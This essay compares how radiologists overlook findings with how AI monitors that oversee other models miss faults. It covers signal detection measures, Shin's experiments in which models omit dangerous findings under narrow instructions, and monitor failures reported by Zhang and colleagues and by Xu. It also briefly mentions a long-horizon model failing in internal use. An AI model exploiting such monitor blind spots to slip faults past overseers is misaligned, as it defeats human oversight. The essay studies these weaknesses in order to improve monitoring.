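# Errors of expectation and perception in human experts, and what they suggest about AI monitors

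## How experts miss things, and what an AI monitor does

Noticing things is part of the job for radiologists, pilots, fingerprint examiners and laboratory scientists, yet they all sometimes overlook what they can easily see once a colleague points to it. These failures are unusually well documented in radiology, because the images are kept and other people can read them again. *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning* (Carmody, Nodine and Kundel, 1981) cites surveys from the 1960s in which radiologists did not report up to 30% of small abnormalities on chest X-rays, although these were visible in hindsight. Carelessness seems to explain little of this. Taylor, whose department found 11,346 discrepancies in more than 477,000 reviewed cases, holds in *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology* (2017) that the evidence is strongly against it.

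AI companies now use AI monitors for similar work. An AI monitor is an AI model that reads another model's output or actions, or its own, and judges whether something is wrong. It matters whether a monitor misses things for the same reasons a radiologist does, because a remedy for one cause of error may do nothing for another.

### Perceptual errors and expectation errors

In a perceptual error, the reviewer never takes in the evidence, either because they didn't look at it or because they looked and it didn't register. In an expectation error, the evidence was available, but a prior belief, an instruction or a hint determined the outcome. Expectation errors also include false reports, since a reviewer who expects a fault may find one in a sound item. The two kinds of miss look the same from the outside. In both cases a radiologist, for example, reports a scan as "normal" when the patient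 has a tumour.

In the 1970s, Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and their colleagues partly separated the causes of missed findings by recording where radiologists looked as they searched chest films for nodules, small round spots that can be an early sign of lung cancer. The eyes jump between short pauses, called fixations, and people see fine detail only near the point of fixation. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes how Kundel and Nodine sorted the missed nodules by how close the gaze came and how long it stayed. If the gaze never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, about three centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away, they counted a search error. If it came that close but stayed for less than 600 milliseconds, they counted a recognition error, because the reader had apparently failed to pick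 the nodule out from the ribs and blood vessels around it. If it stayed longer, they counted a decision error, reasoning that the reader had noticed something and judged it harmless. Search errors made up about 30% of the misses, recognition errors about 25% and decision errors about 45%.

So in roughly seven misses out of ten, the radiologist had looked at the nodule. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, report similar proportions from other studies, but the proportions probably depend on the kind of image. Computed tomography (CT) shows the chest as a stack of thin slices, and Wu and Wolfe suspect that readers who hurry through so many images look directly at fewer of the nodules. A scoping review, *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer*, gives evidence against this, because it found that radiologists rarely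 missed a nodule without having looked at it. It did find decision errors less common in CT than in plain X-rays.

Eye movements between a nodule and other parts of the film are better evidence than gaze time that some readers noticed the nodule and dismissed it. Carmody and colleagues had four radiologists search ten slides, six of them with a nodule. They counted what they called comparative scans, in which the eyes rest on the nodule, jump at least 5 degrees away to another part of the film, and come back. The radiologists did this with 19% of the nodules they reported with high confidence, 83% of those they reported with low confidence, and 86% of those they looked at but did not report. On films without a nodule, only 1.7% of eye movements fitted the same pattern, though this comparison is looser because it counts eye movements, not nodules. The readers seem to have checked a suspicious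 spot against normal anatomy, such as a rib end or a vessel, and decided it was not a nodule.

The 600-millisecond threshold is less certain. Taylor gives it as 480 milliseconds and another group used 1,000, and changing it moves some misses into a different category. Brunyé and colleagues point out that a long gaze can also mean the reader is struggling to identify what they are looking at, which is a problem of recognition. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) object in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* that different abnormalities take different times to recognise, so a single threshold may misclassify some misses. They describe an experiment in which radiologists talked through their search aloud. When the researchers classified the misses by what the radiologists had said, the share of decision errors fell. But talking also reduced the number of misses, so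 the method changes what it is meant to measure.

Kundel and Nodine's categories only partly match the distinction between perception and expectation. Search and recognition errors are perceptual by definition. A decision error may come from expectation, but it may equally be a close call about an ambiguous shadow, uninfluenced by any prior belief. Expectation can also affect where people look. Carmody and colleagues note that radiologists look at samples of a film and leave large parts unexamined, and radiologists choose where to look partly from the reason for the examination. A misleading reason can direct their gaze to the wrong place, so that an expectation causes a perceptual error. Most radiologists in one experiment overlooked a gorilla in a lung scan, an error that also falls somewhere between perception and expectation. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*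 (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes six kinds of failure, so a division into two is coarse. Usage also varies, and Taylor, like many radiologists, applies "perceptual error" to any failure to recognise an abnormality, including some that Kundel and Nodine would call decision errors.

Expectations usually help experts. Taylor cites a study in which a relevant clinical history raised accuracy on chest X-rays from 16% to 72% among trainees and from 38% to 84% among experienced radiologists. A wrong history also shapes what radiologists expect to find, and so misdirects their search.

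### Sensitivity and criterion

Unlike eye tracking, signal detection theory requires only a tally of answers, so it applies to a jury or a piece of software as readily as to a radiologist. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the version that most psychologists use.

An observer judges many items, some with a target and some without, and answers yes or no to each. The theory treats the observer's impression of an item as a single quantity of evidence. Items with a target produce more evidence on average, but the amount varies from item to item, so the two distributions overlap and no observer can be right every time. The observer answers yes whenever the evidence exceeds some cut-off, the criterion. The share of targets that clear the cut-off is the hit rate, which people who test software call recall. The share of target-free items that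 clear it is the false-alarm rate. Two formulas turn these rates into separate measures of ability and caution:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a distance along the normal bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. Sensitivity, d' ("d-prime"), is the gap between the averages of the two distributions. When d' is 0, the observer cannot tell targets from non-targets. The value of c gives the criterion's position relative to the neutral point, where the distributions cross. Because of the minus sign in the formula for c, a positive value means the observer is reluctant to answer yes. Some authors leave out the minus sign, so their positive values mean the observer is inclined to answer yes.

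A reviewer who catches 90% of faulty items and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones has a d' of 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.56, and a c of 0. If the reviewer becomes more cautious about reporting faults, c might rise to 0.8 while d' stays the same. Then z(hit rate) = d'/2 − c, which is 0.48, giving a hit rate of about 68%. Similarly, z(false-alarm rate) = −d'/2 − c, which is −2.08, giving a false-alarm rate of about 2%. The reviewer now misses about 32% of the faults, up from 10%, despite being just as able to tell faulty items from sound ones.

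Another reviewer might also catch 68% of the flawed items but still flag 10% of the sound ones. That reviewer is actually worse at telling the two apart.

| Reviewer | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| More cautious | about 68% | about 2% | 2.56 | 0.80 |
| Less able | about 68% | 10% | 1.76 | 0.40 |

Counting only the misses does not distinguish the cautious reviewer from the less able one. The percentage of right answers is not much better. With equal numbers of faulty and sound items, the cautious reviewer's score drops from 90% to about 83%, which looks like a loss of skill.

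This kind of confusion troubled radiology for years. In 1949 Garland, the president of the Radiological Society of North America, pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov recall that the profession found this disturbing and mysterious until researchers showed that it was partly due to differing criteria. Radiologists then received instructions to check all the images with a liberal criterion, then recheck the positive ones with a conservative criterion. Factory inspectors, similarly, often detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has changed. Correcting the criterion would not work if they had lost sensitivity instead. The extra misses that occur when targets are rare raise the same question of whether the criterion or sensitivity has changed.

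Carmody and colleagues tested whether radiologists would find more nodules if they had to examine every part of a chest film. They divided films into six sections and had radiologists view them piece by piece. The radiologists found no more nodules than they did on whole films, and they made 37% more false positives. With an unchanged hit rate and more false alarms, their sensitivity (d') was lower, probably because the sections kept them from comparing a doubtful spot with the rest of the chest. One radiologist managed to compare by looking back and forth between two sections, and that reader's false positives hardly rose.

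The formulas assume that both distributions are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal width especially doubtful. If the widths differ, d' changes with the criterion, so a change in caution can look like a change in ability. Detecting this problem requires graded answers, such as confidence ratings from 1 to 6, rather than yes-or-no answers. The formula also gives no usable d' for a reviewer with no false alarms and some misses, because z is infinite for a rate of 0 or 1. The most common fix is to replace a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of sound items. With 50 sound items, a reviewer with no false alarms is assigned a false-alarm rate of 1%, which shows how little a small test can establish.

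A low d' often reflects failed perception, and a high c often reflects expectation, but there are exceptions to both. A radiologist gets almost no evidence from a nodule they never look at, so search errors lower d' even when an expectation led them to look elsewhere. A high c can also reflect how serious a mistake would be, rather than a belief about what is likely. For example, juries demand more evidence before they convict when the sentence is severe.

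### What an AI monitor receives and returns

A monitor's input, or context, is all the text and images the model gets for one judgment. It usually begins with instructions that describe the task and the faults to look for, followed by the material to review, such as a transcript of another model's conversation or actions, a piece of code, or an image. The output is a verdict, sometimes with reasons, or a score. If it is a score, someone has to choose the threshold above which it triggers an alert. This threshold is a criterion in the sense of signal detection theory, except that the operator can set it by hand.

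Sheahan's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, to detect and diagnose a model's misbehaviour in real conversations with users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a harder case from July 2026, in which a model for long-running tasks failed during internal use in ways that the existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, then added monitoring of the whole trajectory, meaning all the steps in a model's run, before it restored limited access.

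A radiologist looks at a film piece by piece, but an AI monitor receives its whole context at once, so it has no gaze to track and nothing that corresponds to the 600-millisecond rule. Search errors in Kundel and Nodine's sense also have no obvious counterpart, unless someone trimmed the material before the model received it. Even so, parts of the context may not influence the answer. A detail in an image may be too small for the model to resolve, or a detail in the middle of a long transcript may make no difference to the verdict.

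An AI monitor can pick up expectations from many sources. Training leaves it with assumptions about what is usually wrong and what is usually fine. Its instructions may name one kind of fault and so imply that others matter less. Earlier text in its context may include a previous reviewer's approval, or the reviewed model's explanation of its own conduct.

### Asking openly, then asking under the bias

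A tester can only infer that a model has failed to perceive something, by showing that the model cannot report it even when asked about it directly. To distinguish this from an expectation error, the tester can give the monitor the same material twice, first with an open question, such as what is wrong with this code, and then under a condition that might bias it, such as a narrow task, a reassuring note or an earlier verdict. If the monitor reports the fault when asked openly but misses it under the biasing condition, it has made an expectation error, because the evidence was available and the condition changed the answer. If it misses the fault both times and also gets a pointed question about the exact spot wrong, a failure of perception is more likely. The same comparison exposes false reports, in which a monitor finds a fault in sound material only after a hint that one is there.

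Taylor describes a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays with one collarbone removed from the image. With no cue, about 60% did not notice that it was missing. When the request said that the X-ray was part of a search for spreading cancer, which draws attention to the bones, 17% did not notice. The collarbone was missing both times, so an unreadable film cannot explain most of the misses made without the cue.

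In a further experiment by Carmody and colleagues, the direct question helped much less. A cross marked a spot, a chest film appeared there for at most 480 milliseconds, and three observers said whether the spot held a nodule. At the longest exposure, they detected all of the most visible nodules, about 84% of those of medium visibility and only 53% of the faintest. Exposures longer than 180 milliseconds did not improve detection. The observers missed nearly half of the faintest nodules despite knowing exactly where to look, as would be expected if the difficulty is perceptual. However, there were only three observers, and the very brief exposures kept them from making the back-and-forth comparisons that readers use on a faint spot.

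A pointed question is itself a hint. Asking whether line 40 of a program skips the password check may raise the rate of yes answers, on sound programs as well as faulty ones. A fair comparison therefore includes sound items and computes sensitivity (d') and response criterion (c) for each condition. If c changes but d' doesn't, the bias has changed how much evidence the monitor needs before it reports a fault. A fall in d' means the monitor has become worse at telling faulty material from sound. Each question should also go to the model in a fresh context, because earlier answers can bias later ones. Human studies can't do this, because researchers can't make a radiologist forget a question about a collarbone.

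A right answer to the open question shows that the model can find the fault in that material, but not that it found the fault on the biased run and then set it aside. The biasing text may have kept the detail from registering as a fault in the first place. Calling such a miss an "expectation error" therefore identifies its cause but not the stage at which it happened.

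## Radiologists who missed a gorilla in a lung scan

People who concentrate on one task often fail to notice unexpected things that are fully visible. The psychologists Arien Mack and Irvin Rock named this failure inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, which Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris published in 1999, volunteers watched a video and counted how often the players in white shirts passed a basketball. About half did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. But the task was unfamiliar, and a professional who has searched one kind of image for years might do better.

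### The gorilla among the nodules

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) gave 24 radiologists a task from their own line of work, searching the chest CT scans of five patients for lung nodules, with about three minutes per scan. The scans held ten nodules each on average. In the last scan, a stack of 239 slices, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla measuring 29 by 50 millimetres, roughly the size of a matchbox and 48 times the size of the average nodule. It appeared on five consecutive slices. National Geographic reported that it faded in over the first two, was fully visible on the third and faded out over the last two.

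Afterwards the researchers asked three increasingly specific questions about what the radiologists had noticed. Twenty of the 24, or 83%, did not report the gorilla. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it, so those misses were not search errors in Kundel and Nodine's sense. The researchers also tested 25 people with no medical training, who found fewer nodules than the radiologists. None of them noticed the gorilla.

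Jeremy Wolfe, one of the three researchers, attributed the misses to how the radiologists had framed the task. "They were looking for cancer nodules, not gorillas," he said in a Brigham and Women's Hospital press release. Laboratory studies support this explanation. When people track black shapes and ignore white ones, they notice an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one, and the pattern reverses when they track the white shapes.

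Some of the 20 radiologists who missed the gorilla may have registered more than they reported. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) describes five experiments with 25,000 people in all. In one, a cross flashed for 200 milliseconds and people judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared to one side. When the researchers asked whether anything unusual had appeared, 28.6% said no. When they had to guess which side the line had been on, 63.6% of those who had said no chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected by chance. One would expect this result if about a quarter of them knew the side and the rest guessed.

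In a later experiment, Nartker's team also asked the same question of people who had been shown nothing extra, which gave a false-alarm rate. About 71% of those shown an object said they had noticed something, as did 7% of those shown none. The criterion, c, was therefore 0.45, meaning that people were reluctant to say yes, so a denial is weak evidence that nothing registered. However, these are results for groups, and the object was a line flashed for a fifth of a second, whereas a radiologist can scroll back to an image.

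### Real disease in place of the gorilla

A gorilla in a scan is harmless, so a radiologist who ignores it has arguably done the job. Lauren Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with real disease. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes how 50 radiologists looked for nodules in seven chest CT scans, the last of which also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists (66%) did not report the mass, and 15 (30%) did not report the lymph nodes. The mass was outside the chest wall, and the radiologists were searching for nodules inside it.

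These rates are lower than the 83% for the gorilla, perhaps because the findings mattered clinically. But Hults and colleagues doubt that the study measured pure inattentional blindness. For them, a valid test requires that the object is entirely unexpected, that the main task can be done without noticing it, and that the researchers measure noticing directly. Radiologists are expected to watch for incidental findings, so a breast mass is never wholly unexpected. A reader who spots the lymph nodes may also start looking for other problems. The gorilla study is less like medical practice, but it is a cleaner test because the gorilla was much more unexpected. Hults and colleagues still criticise Drew's team for not stating which answers counted as noticing.

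Another study by Williams and colleagues gives some evidence against the idea that a narrow task makes people miss things elsewhere. They told radiologists that the patients in a set of abdominal scans were donating either a liver or a kidney. The radiologists searched the donated organ more thoroughly, but they found no more abnormalities there than in the other organ. Overall, they detected only 44% of the abnormalities. Each radiologist saw several abnormal scans, so they may have come to expect problems in either organ.

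The largest gorilla study in medicine tested 699 anaesthesiologists and residents in an online survey. The researchers hid a gorilla's head in the shadow of the heart on a chest X-ray, and 34 people (4.9%) mentioned it. The survey asked only whether participants had any comments on the case, so some may have seen the head without mentioning it.

Surgeons show the effect too. In one experiment, they watched a video of an operation with a swab left at the edge of the picture. Of those who had to count the movements of two instruments, 8% noticed the swab, compared with 47% of those who simply watched. In another, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model head that contained a stray screw and a misplaced optic nerve. Those whose display outlined the anatomy steered more accurately, but only one of the 15 noticed either problem, compared with 12 of the 17 who used a standard display.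 Steering accurately therefore did not mean that they had noticed what else was in view.

### Whether expertise protects

Four of Drew's 24 radiologists noticed the gorilla, as did none of the 25 untrained observers, but the groups are too small to show that training helped. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, combined 14 samples from several professions, 1,153 people in total. Of the novices, 62% missed the unexpected item, compared with 56% of the experts. The experts' odds of noticing it were 1.33 times the novices', with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 2.28, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest disadvantage to a large advantage for experts. Whether the item was relevant to the experts' field made no notable difference.

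Individual studies disagree about whether experts notice unexpected things more often than novices. In a simulated traffic stop, a third of experienced police officers failed to notice a pistol on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees. But medical students noticed a patient's unexpected head movements in a video of an operation more often than qualified anaesthesiologists did. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. They think this is a by-product of skill, because analysts learn to ignore whatever doesn't help them match two prints.

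If that is right, more training on the main task will not solve the problem, and hiring for cognitive ability may not either. Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the usual measures of cognitive ability barely predicted who noticed unexpected objects. They suggest adding a review by people who have different expectations or a different task.

### Narrow instructions and AI models

An AI monitor can show a similar failure under a narrow instruction. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) combined eight descriptions of a lung nodule with eight dangerous findings to make 64 short radiology scenarios in text. One of the findings was a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped around a lung can stop the heart from filling. In June 2026, Shin gave every scenario to four models under each of three instructions. The focused instruction asked for a detailed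 work-up of the nodule. The exclusive instruction told the model to report only the nodule and mention nothing else. The open instruction asked for all clinically significant findings. Two AI models judged each response, and it counted as reporting the danger only if both agreed that it did.

Shin calls the difference between the answers the inattentional gap:

gap = report rate under the open question − report rate under the task question

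Shin calculates it only over items that the model reports when asked openly, which excludes items the model cannot recognise.

Shin also ran a version with images, modelled on the gorilla experiments. Shin placed a yellow star or a faint disc over the left or right lung in each of 12 pictures, making 48 images. The models either counted the pairs of ribs or described everything they could see, including anything "unexpected or artificial". The table gives the share of responses that mentioned the dangerous finding or the star.

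| Model | Text: nodule work-up | Text: nodule only | Text: all findings | Star: counting ribs | Star: describing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | about 100% | 0% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | about 100% | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | about 100% | 54% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | about 100% | 50% | 79% |

Asking GPT-4o for a nodule work-up produced a gap of 0.92. When Shin ran the focused scenarios again, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini completed the requested work-up in about nine cases out of ten but left out the dangerous finding in about eight out of ten. As with the surgeons' improved display, a score on the assigned task would not have revealed these omissions.

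The effect was weaker when the danger was more obvious. Shin wrote 36 driving scenarios in which the models had to report on the vehicle ahead while a hazard appeared, such as a child running into the road. The models mentioned the hazard in 58 to 97% of cases under the focused instruction and in 8 to 33% under the exclusive one.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were from 2024, so Shin also gave 24 of the radiology scenarios to three larger models. With an open instruction, all three reported every dangerous finding. Under the focused and exclusive instructions, GPT-5, a reasoning model, reported none of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported between 0 and 9%. GPT-5 often used up its output allowance on reasoning and returned nothing, which left only 9 focused and 21 exclusive cases to compare.

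Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, reporting the danger in 83 to 96% of cases despite the narrow instructions. In one response it flagged "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". Shin then tried a stricter instruction, which forbade any other finding or safety caveat and said that including one would count as a failure. Opus 4.8 still reported the danger in 96% of the scenarios. Shin suggests that AI companies differ in how they weigh following instructions against reporting dangers when they train their models. This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check it. Opus 4.8 was also the newest of the three larger models, which could also explain the difference. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, from the same company, never reported the danger under the stricter instruction.

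In 24 scenarios, Shin varied the number of specific questions about the nodule. With no specific questions, the models reported every dangerous finding. With one, they reported almost none, and their average answer shrank from 1,770 characters to 189. Answers grew longer with two or three questions, and Haiku 4.5 began to mention the danger again, reaching 88% with three, while the OpenAI models stayed at zero. Haiku 4.5 reported more when it had more to do, whereas surgeons noticed less. That fits a model leaving findings out of a short answer better than it fits a model running out of attention.

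### Limits of the design

Shin wrote the scenarios from templates, so the 64 cases contain only eight different dangers. Each case states the danger in words, which removes the hard part of reading a scan. The experiment can show that a narrow request suppresses a report, but not how often this would happen with real scans. In a small pilot with real chest X-rays, one model mentioned an enlarged heart when asked an open question and omitted it when asked to count ribs. The AI judges disagreed too often about real findings for Shin to measure a rate.

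The judging has weaknesses even in the main experiments. In the original runs, the judges saw only the first 1,500 characters of each response, so they would have missed a warning at the end of a long work-up. When the judges read complete responses in the later run, the measured rate at which GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reported the danger in focused cases rose from 8 to 9% to between 19 and 20%. The suppression is still large, but the table probably overstates it somewhat. Both judges, GPT-4o mini and Haiku 4.5, were also among the models tested. Shin rescored Haiku's responses without Haiku as a judge, and no rate moved by more than five percentage points, but there is no matching check for GPT-4o mini. Shin spot-checked the verdicts, but no radiologist reviewed them.

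The image set is effectively smaller than 12 pictures, because two were duplicates, one was a labelled drawing and another was a photograph of X-ray equipment. Leaving these out did not change the direction of any comparison. More seriously, the open question hinted at the answer by mentioning artificial objects. GPT-4o described an artificial object in 36% of its answers on 11 pictures with nothing added. Its d' under the open question was 1.38, so it could distinguish pictures with and without an added object, but its c was about −0.4, which means it was inclined to say yes. Part of its 96% for the star may therefore come from guessing.

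Neither OpenAI model ever mentioned an object while counting ribs, whether or not one was present. Because the hit and false-alarm rates were both zero, the formulas give no usable d', so the result does not show whether counting made the models less able to detect the star or only less inclined to mention it.

### Obeying or failing to see

A sceptic can reasonably object that a model that reports only the nodule because it was told to is following instructions, which has nothing to do with blindness. Shin replies that instructions cause the human failure too. People miss the gorilla in the video because they have been told to count passes. In a medical case that Shin cites, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning from a metal fragment in the eye when the question was whether the patient had a melanoma. On this view, instructions narrow the attention of both people and models,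 so a model that is following instructions can still be blind to what it leaves out.

The reply fails for the exclusive instruction to mention only the nodule. Simons and Chabris told people what to count but didn't tell them to keep quiet about everything else, and both they and Drew's team asked afterwards whether people had noticed anything. A radiologist told to mention only the nodule could see a collapsed lung and leave it out, and Shin's scoring would count that as a miss. The zeros in the "nodule only" column therefore measure compliance and aren't evidence of anything like inattentional blindness, though they are a good reason not to give a medical model such an instruction.

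Shin's reply is much more convincing for the focused instruction. A request for a detailed work-up does not forbid other findings, and a doctor who noticed a tension pneumothorax while writing one would be expected to mention it, as Opus 4.8 usually did. Following the instruction does not require leaving the finding out, so the narrow task must have caused the omission in some other way. The rib count most closely copies the human experiments, and it does not forbid other findings either. But a number is a good answer to a request for a count, and a yellow star poses no danger, so leaving it out is less clearly a mistake.

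Even with the focused instruction, a reply that omits the finding does not show that the model failed to see it. Drew's team could ask the radiologists afterwards what they had noticed, but asking a model would show little, because it still has the scenario in its context and can reread it before answering. These omissions are expectation errors by the comparison of open and biased questions described earlier. The model may have lost the finding while interpreting the scenario or while writing the answer, and the effect of answer length suggests it happened during the writing.

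An AI monitor can detect a fault without that fault affecting the final verdict. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a monitor that scored conversations between customers and a coffee company's ordering assistant. The monitor could mark the assistant down on intent, brand voice or personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. Across 220 conversations it wrote 125 such notes, 114 of them about faults in the cart or in the step where a customer confirms an order. It had no category for such faults and filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". None of the notes led to a failed check, because the company's software ignored the monitor's scores when deciding whether a conversation had passed. Anyone who looked only at the final result would have thought the monitor had missed these faults.

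*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives similar evidence from six models that handle both images and text, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o. The researchers gave the models requests with a hidden flaw, such as a question about an object that was not in the picture. The models often went along with the request, but simple changes to the prompt led them to object. The flaw was in the request itself, rather than in the material under review as in Shin's scenarios.

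### Naming what to check

A narrow question can suppress a finding, but a general question can also work badly, as Xu (2026) found in one case in *The Oversight Gap*. A monitor read a short exchange in which a customer asked for personal information and an assistant supplied it. The monitor had to block the answer if it came from another customer's data and approve it otherwise. In the easiest version, the wrong answers were also the wrong kind of information. A customer who asked for a delivery address might receive "O+", a blood type.

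Xu measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad answers blocked and the share of good answers approved, so guessing scores 50%. Nine models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 60.9%. A 20-line program that checked each value against a list scored 100%. Several models gave almost the same verdict regardless of the value. Xu found no sign that more capable models did better, but nine models are too few to rule that out.

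Xu then added one sentence asking whether the value was of the right kind for the field. In the seven models Xu tested both ways, balanced accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. Blocking more answers could not alone explain the rise, because it would also have blocked more good ones. The models could evidently recognise a blood type in the place of an address, but most did not do so until they were told to check. The remaining gap of 16 points to 100% is unexplained, though a lack of ability could account for some of it.

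Radiologists benefit from the same kind of help. Hults and colleagues describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients with a known type of lesion. Neuroradiologists doing a routine read missed the lesions in 21 patients, while two radiologists told to look for that lesion found at least one in an average of about 55 patients. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a related result for AI monitors that check clinical notes for missing information. Rewording the question, taking several votes and allowing more reasoning did not make the monitors reliable, but they did much better when checking for one named fact at a time.

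An open question worked in Shin's scenarios probably because a tension pneumothorax obviously belongs in a list of significant findings. A blood type in an address field is also obvious once someone mentions it, but a monitor asked only whether data has leaked may not check for it. Naming the check helps only with faults that someone has foreseen.

### A second reviewer with an open question

Shin tested a way to catch faults that nobody has named, similar to the further review that Hults and colleagues recommend for doctors. GPT-4o mini wrote a focused report on each of 24 radiology scenarios and mentioned none of the dangerous findings. Shin then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each report with the original description of the scan and asked it to flag any critical finding that the report had left out. It found all 24 omissions every time Shin ran the test.

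A reviewer that raised an alarm every time would also have recovered all 24, so Shin ran the same procedure on 24 matched scenarios with no danger beyond the nodule. Sonnet 4.6 raised a false alert in three of them (12%), but did not invent an emergency in any. In one, it disputed the follow-up recommended for the nodule. In the other two, it objected that the report had omitted reassuring details, such as that something had not changed.

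These rates are uncertain because there are so few scenarios. A reviewer that recovers only 86% of omissions on average could still get 24 out of 24 by luck, and the true false-alert rate could be between about 3% and 32%. The scenarios also share a handful of templates, so they are weaker evidence than 24 unrelated cases would be.

The test does not show whether a second model was necessary. GPT-4o mini reported nearly all the dangerous findings when Shin asked it the open question, so a second pass by the same model might have worked as well. The reviewer had also been told to look for omissions, and the omissions were textbook emergencies. It might do much worse with something like Xu's misplaced blood type, which a monitor can read without recognising as a fault.

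According to Shin, the review takes one extra model run per report, plus the time people spend on false alerts. That time could be considerable where dangers are rare. If 10 scans in 1,000 contained an unreported emergency, a reviewer with these rates would catch all 10 and raise about 124 false alerts on the other 990.

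## The second abnormality missed after the first is found

The radiologists who missed the gorilla were looking for something else, but radiologists also miss the kinds of abnormality they are looking for. They seem to do so more often after they have already found one. After a car crash, for example, a doctor may report an obvious broken hip and overlook a faint crack in the pelvis. Adamo and colleagues cite an estimate that such misses account for up to a third of certain reading errors.

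Tuddenham and Smith described the pattern in the 1960s. They thought a reader who finds an abnormality feels that the image now makes sense, so stops looking. Radiologists named the effect satisfaction of search, but nobody tested the explanation for about 30 years.

On bone films with several abnormalities, radiologists have found the first about 78% of the time and later ones about 40%. If "first" means whichever one the reader finds first, a similar gap could arise even if finding one abnormality had no effect on finding the next. Suppose each film shows two fractures, and a radiologist has a 53% chance of finding each, whether or not they find the other. The radiologist would find at least one fracture on 78% of the films and both on 28%, so on the films where they found one, they would find the other only 36% of the time. Real abnormalities also differ in difficulty, and readers tend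 to find the easier one first, which widens the gap further.

### The same film with and without a nodule

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990), in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, avoided this problem by measuring how well radiologists detected one unchanged abnormality. They took chest films with a real abnormality, the "native lesion", and made a second version of each with a simulated nodule added elsewhere. Radiologists judged both versions, but the researchers analysed only the answers about the native lesion. Since the lesion was identical in both versions and the nodule did not cover it, any difference in detection had to come from the nodule.

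The radiologists also rated their confidence, so the researchers could draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves from strict to lenient. The area under the curve measures ability separately from caution. It was smaller when the nodule was present (p = 0.025, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the nodule had no effect). A related measure, similar to d', also fell (p = 0.017). The results were weaker when the researchers pooled all the radiologists' answers into a single curve (p = 0.080 and 0.047).

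So the added nodule made the radiologists worse at recognising the native lesions, not just more reluctant to report them. According to Adamo and colleagues, the early studies on plain film mostly found fewer hits with no change in false alarms. But later studies with computed radiographs more often found that hits and false alarms fell together, as they do when readers become more reluctant to report (a higher criterion, c). Nobody knows why the pattern changed, though viewing time does not seem to explain it.

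Berbaum's design also ignores the order in which a radiologist finds things. The nodule might do harm even on films where the reader never notices it, a possibility that Adamo and colleagues call the "mere presence effect". Psychologists have tried to isolate the effect of finding a target by asking students to search for Ts among Ls, then counting only the displays on which they found an obvious T before a faint one. But this brings back the problem with the bone films, because it selects displays on which the faint T was hard to find. Becker and colleagues therefore worked out how often people would find the faint target second if the two finds were independent. Their formula simplifies to:

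expected rate = P(A) × q / [P(A) × q + 1 − P(A)]

P(A) is the share of two-target displays on which people find the faint target. Among the displays on which they find both, q is the share on which they find the faint one second. In the example with two fractures, P(A) is 0.53 and q is 0.5, so the expected rate is again 36%. Only a lower rate suggests that finding one target interfered with finding the other. In one set of data, this correction reduced the effect from 1.63 to 0.95 standard deviations, which is still large.

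### Why "satisfaction" is a poor name

Ending the search early cannot explain most of the abnormalities that radiologists miss in chest films, because they had looked at about 90% of them. Berbaum's group also found that radiologists spent about the same time on films with two abnormalities as on films with one. If they stopped after the first find, they would spend less time on films with two, because they would come across one of them sooner. Another experiment did find shorter searches, but it allowed only 30 seconds per film, and the readers ran out of time on more than 80% of trials. Eye tracking showed that people searching for letters rarely stopped immediately after the first find.

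Stopping early may still explain some of the misses. People who searched for less time after their first find missed more second targets, even after researchers accounted for differences in people's ability to sustain attention. People who expected a second target searched for longer. But these are correlations, and the word "satisfaction" describes at most a small part of what happens. Psychologists now call the errors subsequent search misses, a name that does not imply a cause.

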